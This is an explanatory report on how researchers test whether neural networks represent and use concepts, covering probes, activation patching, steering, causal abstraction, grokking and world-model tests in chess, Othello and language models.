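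To find new concepts, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass on to another to help it with a task. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, as a linear probe does. But instead of using human labels, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with sequences that it rejected. If z⁺ is the activation vector t moves into the preferred sequence and z⁻ is the corresponding vector in a rejected one, they looked for the vector v that solves:

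minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero, so the concept involves as few activations as possible. The condition means that the concept is more strongly present in the plan AlphaZero chose. A vector of zeros satisfies the formula as written, so the method needs some positive gap between the two sides of the inequality to give a useful answer. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality.

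Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the resulting vectors after two tests. They first tested whether each vector could be taught, by finding positions that exemplified it and training another AI system, which didn't know the concept, on those positions. If that system didn't improve at similar positions, they discarded the vector. They then tested whether the vector was novel by checking if it contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's own games but not in those from human games. According to their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second a further 27.1%. If the second figure refers to the vectors that remained, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

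One position illustrates the kind of concept that survived. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes time and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and they warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

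They then tried to teach the concepts to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. Each worked on 36 to 48 puzzles. They first solved some without help, then saw AlphaZero's moves in positions that exemplified the concepts, and then tried new positions. Schut and colleagues report that the results suggest the grandmasters got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and that their comments showed they understood and appreciated its plans. The preprint also includes an unsuccessful case.

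The sample is very small. Even if half of a grandmaster's puzzles came before the teaching and half after it, each score would rest on at most 24 positions, so one puzzle would change it by more than four percentage points. The study as described also had no comparison group of players who solved the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they got used to the puzzles. They could also have learned a general lesson, for example that the obvious attacking move is usually wrong in these positions, without learning the particular concepts.

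Testing for teachability filters out meaningless vectors, since Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would not help the student. It also fits the view that a concept should help with new cases, whether or not it matches a human concept. But if the positions chosen to illustrate a chess concept happen to share some other property, a student might improve by learning that property instead.

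The test can also reject real concepts. An idea may be too hard for the student to learn from a few examples, or may help only a player who can search as many continuations as AlphaZero. A vector may also produce good teaching examples even though AlphaZero doesn't use it to choose moves. A fairer test with the grandmasters would give some players the same number of AlphaZero's moves, but from positions chosen without regard to any concept, and see whether those who studied examples of the concept improve more.

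## Changing the internal activity to see whether the concept is used

A probe can show that a network's activity contains information about which object is inside, but an intervention is needed to test whether the network uses that information. If the network relies on part of its activity because that part represents being inside, a researcher who changes it partway through a run should be able to predict how the answer will change.

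### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activity from one run of a network into another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used it to find the attention heads that matter when a language model works out a relation from examples. For antonyms, the steps are:

1. Run the model on clean prompts, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and record the average output of each attention head.
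2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", whose examples no longer share a relation. Note the probability of the right answer, "dirty".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from the clean runs, and note the new probability of "dirty".

The change in probability is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE(a) = P(y | p̃, a := ā) − P(y | p̃)

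Here a is the head's output, ā is its average over the clean runs, p̃ is the corrupted prompt and y is the right answer. Suppose the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, and 0.15 when the head's output is replaced with ā. The effect is 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12. If replacing the same head's output raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.13 on a second corrupted prompt, the effect there is 0.08, and the head's average effect over the two prompts is 0.10. The average effect is zero if the replacement changes neither probability.

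The corrupted prompt has the same layout, second words and final question as a clean one, so the head restores mostly the relation between the words. The test shows that the head's output can push the model towards the answer, but not that the model would fail without that head. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the head from a clean run.

### Two ways of choosing attention heads

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the heads that drive a model's answers also represent a relation the same way across question formats. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended English questions, open-ended French or Spanish questions, and multiple-choice English questions. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, for a total of 1,050. The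 four models were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion.

They first ranked the attention heads by their average causal indirect effect across all relations and formats. A function vector is the sum of the top heads' outputs. Earlier researchers had found that adding the antonym function vector to a model's activity could make it continue "fast:" with "slow", although the prompt contained no examples.

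Their second ranking used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that involves no intervention. For each head, they made a table of how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, measured by the angle between the two output vectors. They made a second table with a 1 for each pair that shared a relation, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables. A head scores high if, for example, its outputs for an English antonym question and a multiple-choice antonym question are more similar than its outputs for an English antonym question and an English plural question. Adding the outputs of the heads that rank highest by this score gives a concept vector.

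The two rankings picked out almost entirely different heads. The table shows how many heads they had in common.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The larger Llama model has 5,120 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about two. An overlap of six is low but above chance, and the same is true of the other three models. The first columns matter more because only a few heads in each model had a measurable effect on the answers.

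In the larger Llama model, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had a similarity close to zero. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but still partly reflected the format, since those from the same question type had an average similarity of 0.55.

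Copying activity between prompts of the same format might favour heads that are tied to that format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore copied each head's output from one format into corrupted prompts of another, in all six combinations. Function-vector heads ranked highest again, and none of the five main concept-vector heads ever ranked in the top five.

In this check, when Opiełka and colleagues copied activity from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. So the output of at least one head works across formats, even though the function vectors look unrelated. This complicates their conclusion. They argue that a shared concept should make the vectors similar, but a small shared component could have a large effect on the answer and hardly change the angle between two long vectors.

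### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the network's activity instead of replacing part of it:

h ← h + αv

The vector h is the activity at one layer, v is the function vector or concept vector, and α sets the steering strength. Opiełka and colleagues steered models on ambiguous prompts that mixed three examples of one relation with two English-to-French translations. Without steering, the models tended to translate the final word, and the steering was meant to make them follow the other relation instead.

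For one prompt ending in "salty", the larger Llama model gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which continuation gained most from antonym vectors taken from prompts in different formats.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
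| Open-ended French | The start of a French word for "sweet", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The bracket appears because the answers in the multiple-choice prompts had the form "(d)". Function vectors therefore carried the way of answering as well as the relation. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the output towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, so they seem to have partly carried a general signal to answer in a foreign language. By contrast, when the ambiguous prompt was in Spanish, a concept vector from English antonym prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, not the English one.

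Across the other relations and models, concept vectors had more consistent but usually smaller effects. They did very little when the prompt had no examples. An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), reported that function vectors succeeded 58% of the time without examples in the larger Llama model, while concept vectors succeeded only 2% of the time.

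The strength of the steering also limits what these results can show. In the 2026 experiments, α was 10 for three of the models and 15 for the fourth. Later layers that respond to a signal at ten times its usual size may not respond to it at its usual size. Opiełka and colleagues also chose α and the number of heads by testing settings on antonym prompts in all three formats, so the "salty" example comes from the relation they used to tune the method.

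### If use and invariance come apart

On this report's account of concepts, the same state must meet both the use and invariance criteria. Function vectors drive the answers but change with the format. Concept vectors are much more stable, but there is little evidence that the model normally relies on them. If this picture is complete, these models answer antonym questions with several format-specific routines and make little use of their most abstract representation of the relation.

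If a network handled the framed-object puzzle in this way, with a separate routine for each grid size, a probe could find "inside" in every grid even though the network failed on a size it had no routine for.

Patching may have underestimated the concept-vector heads, though. It replaces one head's output at a time, so heads that work only in combination will score close to zero. The corrupted prompts also contain no consistent relation, and Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but can't supply a missing one. A head that the model relied on in every ordinary antonym question could therefore fail this test.

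They suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept-vector heads might be a backup that normally has no influence. For the first explanation, they cite Anthropic researchers who found some features that are active whenever a text mentions a capital city and others that are active just before the model names one. The two sets of heads lie in similar layers, which supports the second explanation because one would expect detection to happen in earlier layers.

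An experiment could help decide between these explanations. A researcher could take an ordinary antonym prompt, replace the outputs of all the concept-vector heads with those from a synonym prompt, and check whether the output of the function-vector heads shifts towards synonyms. If it did, the model would be using its invariant representation indirectly. If nothing changed, the backup explanation would look more plausible.

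In the 2025 study, the concept vectors for open-ended questions grouped by relation even when the model's answer was wrong. A model can therefore identify the relation correctly and still fail to produce a suitable word.

### Antonyms in three languages

Researchers at Anthropic reported a seemingly more favourable result in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, to complete a sentence about the opposite of "small". Using a method related to sparse autoencoders, they broke the model's activity into features and traced how each contributed to later ones. Some features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while others varied with the language of the prompt.

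The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and put in features for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave a word for "cold". The relation, the word and the language were separate enough that they could change one without changing the others. This is evidence of both use and invariance in the same features, and of recombination.

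The result doesn't necessarily conflict with those of Opiełka and colleagues. The Anthropic prompts differed in language but not in question type. In the 2025 Llama experiments, function vectors from open-ended prompts also grouped by relation across two languages, and the grouping failed only for multiple choice. A model could have one state for "opposite" that works in many languages and still handle multiple-choice questions separately. The experiments also used different models and units of analysis, so they don't establish whether Claude would show the same difference between question types.

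### Symbols in a made-up rule

An antonym task depends on what the model already knows about words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used a task that depends only on which items are the same. In an ABA sequence, such as "lamp river lamp", the third item repeats the first. In an ABB sequence, it repeats the second. The model saw two complete sequences and had to finish a third. The items were random tokens, so no association between them could help. Meta's Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time.

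To find activity that stood for an item's role, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same token played different roles. A shortened pair, with one complete sequence instead of two, might look like this:

| Prompt | Complete sequence | Sequence to finish | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp river lamp | tree door | tree |
| ABB | river lamp lamp | door tree | tree |

Both complete sequences end in "lamp", and the right answer to both prompts is "tree". Suppose we copy activity from the model's run on the ABB prompt into its run on the ABA prompt. If that activity carries the rule or the role of the last item, the model should apply ABB to "tree door" and answer "door". It can't have got "door" by copying the ABB prompt's answer, which is "tree".

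Yang and colleagues measured the change with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The effect is the lead of the predicted new answer over the old one after the intervention, minus its lead before:

s = (new answer − old answer, after) − (new answer − old answer, before)

If "door" scores 2 and "tree" 7 before the intervention, and "door" scores 6 and "tree" 4 after it, then s = (6 − 4) − (2 − 7) = 7. A second kind of pair had the same rule but swapped tokens in the unfinished sequence. An effect on these pairs indicates that the activity represents the token itself.

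The interventions pointed to three groups of attention heads. In early layers, changing the activity of one group at the last item of each complete sequence changed the rule the model followed. Yang and colleagues call these "symbol abstraction heads" because they seem to turn particular tokens into the roles A and B. Changing the "symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers affected which role the model predicted next, and changing the "retrieval heads" in later layers affected which token it produced for that role.

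Other evidence fits this account. At the third item, the symbol abstraction heads mostly attended to the first item in ABA sequences and to the second in ABB sequences. Their outputs were similar for items with the same role even when the tokens differed, while the retrieval heads' outputs were similar for the same token. Yang and colleagues also report that removing heads showed that the mechanism was necessary for the task.

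Here, the states that stay the same across tokens also affect the answer, so the model uses those invariant states. But the invariance is only across tokens. "Repeat the first item" and "repeat the second item" describe the two rules as well as A and B do, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the early heads pass on an item's position within its sequence. A model with a general idea of sameness should also handle longer sequences, or three items with unrelated ones in between. Interventions on such prompts would show whether the model relies on the same heads.

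The mechanism doesn't seem to require a large model or a vast collection of text. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on this kind of task also developed symbol abstraction heads. But they reproduced only some of the signs found in the large model, and they used a different mechanism, a rotation, to apply the rule to the unfinished sequence.

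### "Previous" and "next"

"Next" is another relation that should not depend on the items, but Opiełka and colleagues found no shared representation of it in their 2025 study. They tested "previous" and "next" in the two Llama models using familiar lists, such as days and months, and rows of letters or words containing an asterisk. In the row ". a c . * b . d", for example, the letter before the asterisk is c and the letter after it is b.

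The best attention head had a similarity score of 0.75 for relations between words, such as antonyms, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The activity grouped by the kind of list or by whether the items were letters or words. Yet the larger model got 98% of the familiar lists and 62% of the asterisk tasks right, so it must have had some way of doing them.

Opiełka and colleagues connected this with the altered-alphabet puzzles of Lewis and Mitchell. The larger Llama model got 35% right on 20 puzzles with the normal alphabet. Its accuracy fell to 10% with two letters out of place and to zero with ten. Each version of the alphabet also produced its own cluster of activity, as one would expect if the model had no reusable concept of what comes next.

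The connection is plausible but weak. The model solved only seven of the 20 puzzles (35%) even in the normal version, and its failures could come from the format or from trouble keeping track of positions. The tasks may also call on different concepts. Knowing that Tuesday follows Monday requires remembering a list, while finding the letter after an asterisk requires looking along a row. English uses "next" for both, but people might also solve them in different ways.

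Opiełka and colleagues could also have missed a shared representation, because they looked for heads whose overall outputs pointed in similar directions. They acknowledge that a model might encode "next" non-linearly. They showed that "next" has no invariant linear representation of the kind that antonyms have in the same models. This is a reason to doubt that high accuracy on days and months reflects a general concept, but it doesn't show that the concept is absent.

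### Interchange interventions

The experiments so far tested which parts of a network affect its answer. A more ambitious approach is to test a complete hypothesis about how the network computes that answer. Causal abstraction is the idea that the hypothesis is correct if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the hypothesis.

For the framed-object puzzle, suppose every grid has one object on the left and one on the right, with a frame around one of them. The hypothesis has two steps. First find which side the frame is on, and store the result in a variable S. Then keep the object on side S. To test it, a researcher runs the network on two grids:

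- Base grid: a blue square inside the frame on the left, and a red circle outside it on the right. The network keeps the blue square.
- Source grid: a green triangle outside the frame on the left, and a yellow cross inside it on the right. The network keeps the yellow cross.

The researcher then runs the network on the base grid again, but replaces the activity that is supposed to hold S with the corresponding activity from the source grid. This is called an interchange intervention. Under the hypothesis, changing S to "right" selects the object on the right of the base grid, so the network should now keep the red circle.

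| The copied activity carries | New answer to the base grid |
|---|---|
| Which side the frame is on | Red circle |
| What the object to keep looks like | Yellow cross |
| Nothing that the network uses at this point | Blue square |

If the network answered with the red circle, that would be strong evidence, because the red circle is the wrong answer to the puzzle and the network would not normally give it. As with a probe, the researcher has to vary colour and position separately. Otherwise, activity that recorded which side the red object was on could have the same effects.

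After testing many such pairs, the researcher can report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions in which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

Researchers have applied this method to a task that psychologists use with children and apes. The network receives two pairs of objects and classifies whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs, such as two identical shapes and two identical faces, or if they differ within both pairs. The natural hypothesis is that the network compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes how experimenters could not match the intermediate results to separate groups of neurons in a trained network, but found a match after rotating the space of activations.

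A rotation lets a researcher change information spread across several neurons. Suppose S depends on the sum of two neurons, while their difference carries other information. The neurons' values are 3 and 1 in the base run and 1 and 5 in the source run. To copy only S, the researcher sets the neurons to 4 and 2, which gives the source's sum, 6, and keeps the base's difference, 2. A search procedure learns the rotation by trying to make the network's answers match the hypothesis's predictions.

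### Maps that do the work themselves

A rotation is a simple map between the network's activity and the variables of the hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions a suitable one exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that each layer still contains all the information in the input, that activity at each layer can produce every possible answer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

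In the pairs task, a map can create a step that the network never takes. A system could compare the first pair and separately compute the final answer, without ever comparing the second pair on its own. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match as well. A map can calculate this and count the result as a variable in the system, which then seems to compute in the three steps of the hypothesis.

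Sutter and colleagues showed that this problem occurs in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana", and tested the hypothesis that the model records which of the two names is repeated and then produces the other. Using a small neural network as a flexible map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. On the pairs task, the most flexible map reached above 80% with a random network.

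A map that is complicated enough can do the task itself, as an over-powerful probe can, by computing what the answer should be and setting the activity accordingly. Intervening on the network doesn't prevent this.

Limiting the map to rotations helps a lot. In the Juana and Kristi task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear maps for this reason but can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have been doing part of the task too. If a network stores "inside" in a non-linear way, a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss it.

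A second safeguard is to test the map on material that differs from its training examples. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. A map that captured how the model tracks names should have worked for any name.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the proof. Even an elaborate map lets a researcher control the network, so in a minimal sense the network does implement the algorithm. But people rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen. If a child compares pairs in the way the hypothesis describes, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. A hypothesis is useful if it predicts such cases, and a contrived map gives no reason to expect that it will. The paper cites an experiment by Huang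 and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict which variants of a task a model would get right.

This is a good reply, and it also makes high accuracy less convincing. For the framed object, 96% accuracy on grids like those used to find the map would mean little on its own. The same map would also have to work with new colours, sizes and frames.

### Many explanations for one network

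Even with strict limits on the map, more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simple logical steps can compute this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is, and accept either.

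Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers when the rest is removed. On average, each circuit's activity could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 different ways. They then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

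The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

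One response is that a language model has to do so many things that fewer alternative explanations would fit it. The results with several tasks give this some support, but Méloux and colleagues point out that someone would have to show that the problem disappears at larger scales. Another response is that explanations don't have to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. If an explanation lets researchers predict and control a network, perhaps it doesn't matter that another would too.

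Equally good explanations of a network can differ in detail and still all include the same concept. If a thousand circuits all include a step that determines which object is inside the frame, and differ only in which neurons carry it out, the network uses "inside" on every account. But if one explanation includes that step and another, equally good, does not, the researcher can't tell whether the network uses the concept. In the "exclusive or" network, the rival algorithms have different intermediate steps, so no intervention that both pass can show that the network computes "at least one is true". The researcher needs new inputs or tasks for which the two algorithms lead to different predictions.

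### Effects that don't occur in normal running

An intervention can also produce the predicted answer by a route the network never otherwise uses. Méloux and colleagues recount that Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and called such routes dormant pathways.

A made-up network shows how this can happen. Neuron A is 1 when the frame is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Neuron B is always 0 when the network runs normally, but if it became negative, the network would keep the object on the right. Other neurons determine the network's normal answers.

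| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run, frame on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source run, frame on the right | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base run with the source's sum | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Copying the sum from the source run makes B negative, so the network keeps the object on the right, as the hypothesis predicts. A carries the information about the side of the frame but normally doesn't affect anything. The intervention makes that information affect the answer by changing B, which otherwise carries none of it. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores the side of the frame in the sum of A and B.

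Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found in this way still lets researchers predict and manipulate what the network does. That may be enough for someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't satisfy the criterion of use, which concerns how the network gets its answers when nobody is interfering.

Researchers can check for this by comparing the altered activity with activity recorded in ordinary runs. In the example, the comparison would show that B has taken a value it never has in an ordinary run. Researchers can also copy each neuron separately. Copying A alone doesn't change the output because no later layer uses A, and copying B alone doesn't change it because B is 0 in both runs.

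## Small networks where the right concept is known in advance

It was easy to see what went wrong with neurons A and B because someone had designed them. Researchers can get some of the same advantage with real networks by training small ones on tasks whose structure they know completely, such as arithmetic, board games or the orbits of planets. They can then compare that structure with what the network learned, and sometimes test the network on every possible input.

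### Addition as rotation

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. There are only 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113), and the network trained on less than a third of them. It eventually learned to answer the others too, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how:

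1. The network represents each number a as a position on a circle, using cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the hand goes round as a runs from 0 to 113.
2. It multiplies these values to find the position of the sum, since cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A similar identity gives sin(w(a + b)).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right.

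A 12-hour clock shows why the network needs several values of k. Nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or two o'clock. On this dial (k = 1), the right answer scores 1, but one and three o'clock score nearly as much, at 0.87. On a dial whose hand moves five times as fast (k = 5), the right answer still scores 1, while one and three o'clock score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour. The 113-hour network used five such dials.

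Nanda and colleagues found the predicted waves in the network's weights and activations. Removing the five frequencies ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did no harm. This is unusually good evidence that a network contains a particular representation and uses it. Researchers can also check the network's answers to all 12,769 questions, so it can't be following a rule like "keep what is inred", which goes wrong only in cases nobody has tried.

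Networks like this one often memorise first. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) describe a typical run on a related task, division on a clock with 97 hours. The transformer got at least 99% of its training questions right within 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps it got almost none of the questions it had not trained on right. Its score on those questions then rose quickly and reached 99% after about 79,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

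The change inside Nanda and colleagues' network was gradual. They measured how well it would do with only the five frequencies and how well without them. The waves grew stronger while the network still scored poorly on new questions. Its score rose only later, as the memorised answers faded under weight decay, which keeps pulling weights towards zero during training. So for a long time the network contained a partly built general method that its answers didn't reveal.

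Later work showed that networks can also learn methods other than rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described networks that average the two positions instead of multiplying them. The midpoint between nine and five o'clock lies on the line through one and seven o'clock. So does the midpoint of any other pair that adds up to two o'clock, such as twelve and two, so the line identifies the answer. If the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the clock whatever the answer is, so the network needs other dials for those pairs. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used several at once. So even an experimenter who knows the answer to every question can't be sure which algorithm a network will learn.

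### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

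The researchers used probes to decode from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. They then altered the activations to change the colour of a disc. The network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it. The network therefore meets the information and use criteria for the state of the board.

The original probes had to be non-linear. Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if they were trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. "Mine" means the discs of the player about to move. This distinction is more useful to the network than colour because it has to predict moves for both players. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network had no accurate record of the board.

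The later dispute is about how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the network uses a large collection of narrow rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the post, a rule that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule can go wrong if A4 was legal only because it trapped discs in another direction. A person learns one rule about trapped lines, which covers every square and all eight directions.

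These descriptions are compatible. The local rules could fill in a record of the board, which later layers then use to choose a move. The network would then represent the board but might have no concept of a trapped line, which someone would need to play on a larger board. Changing the colour of a disc in this record tests only whether the network uses the record, so the test can't show how the network produces it.

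### Street maps

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a network keeps track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

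Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations are possible after both. Their compression test checks whether the network treats the two sequences alike. If two sequences lead to different positions, some continuations are possible after one but not the other. The distinction test checks whether the network can find the shortest such continuations. The random program fails the distinction test because it allows every continuation from every position.

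The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The networks predicted a possible next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's location. But the new tests showed that the networks were far from having a coherent map. When the researchers reconstructed the street plan implied by the directions, it included flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The networks' ability to plan routes also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

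The compression test is strict. Two routes to the same place score zero as a pair if the network allows even one continuation after one route but not the other, so a few rare mistakes could make a mostly correct map look much worse than it is. The detours are more convincing, since even a rough map should help a driver recover from an unexpected turn.

These tests are better at showing that a network lacks a coherent map than that it has one. Li and colleagues point out that a mere lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe. Results also depend on the training data. An Othello network trained on synthetic games did well on Vafa and colleagues' tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Synthetic games probably reach a wider variety of boards, so fewer wrong rules would fit them.

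### How a network extends a small dataset

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a network by giving it something new to learn. A learner with only a few examples must guess the rest, and no way of guessing is best for every possible rule. Its guesses therefore reveal its assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias.

One of their networks learned to predict steps along a line with five positions. Each step was "left", "right" or "stay", and every sequence began at position 1. So "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2. The test then has four steps:

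1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, which means training it further on this new task.
3. Ask it to label other sequences.
4. Start again with new random labels, 100 times in all.

No particular guess has to be right, because the examples may leave some positions unlabelled. What matters is the pattern over many repetitions. A network that relies on position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. It should not consistently give the same label to sequences that end in different places. If m(x) is the network's label for sequence x, the two measures are:

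R = P(m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ end in the same state)

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ end in different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both R and D so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the line with five positions, the transformer always predicted a legal next step but scored only 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D.

For Othello, the state is the whole board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to answer three ordinary questions about the board. The table compares a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves with one that started from random weights.

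| Measure | Random starting weights | Trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| R, same label for the same board | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| D, different labels for different boards | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Whether there are more black or white discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves helped the transformer a great deal with the three questions, whose answers depend only on the board. So the trained network had learned something reusable about the board. R and D did not detect this. Judging by them alone, the training did nothing to make the transformer rely on the board, and may have made it rely on the board less.

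The random labels may be part of the reason. A player who could see the board perfectly might still guess that two nearly identical boards have the same label, which would lower her D. But random labels don't explain the low R, because she would always give the same board the same label. The transformer must have been relying partly on something else in the sequence, such as the order of the moves.

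Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal. The transformer's D was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves. That is understandable, since the network had learned only to predict moves, and these differences between boards didn't affect them.

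### Orbits and Newton's law

The best-known part of the 2025 study concerns gravity. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else. The force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

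Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits well. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

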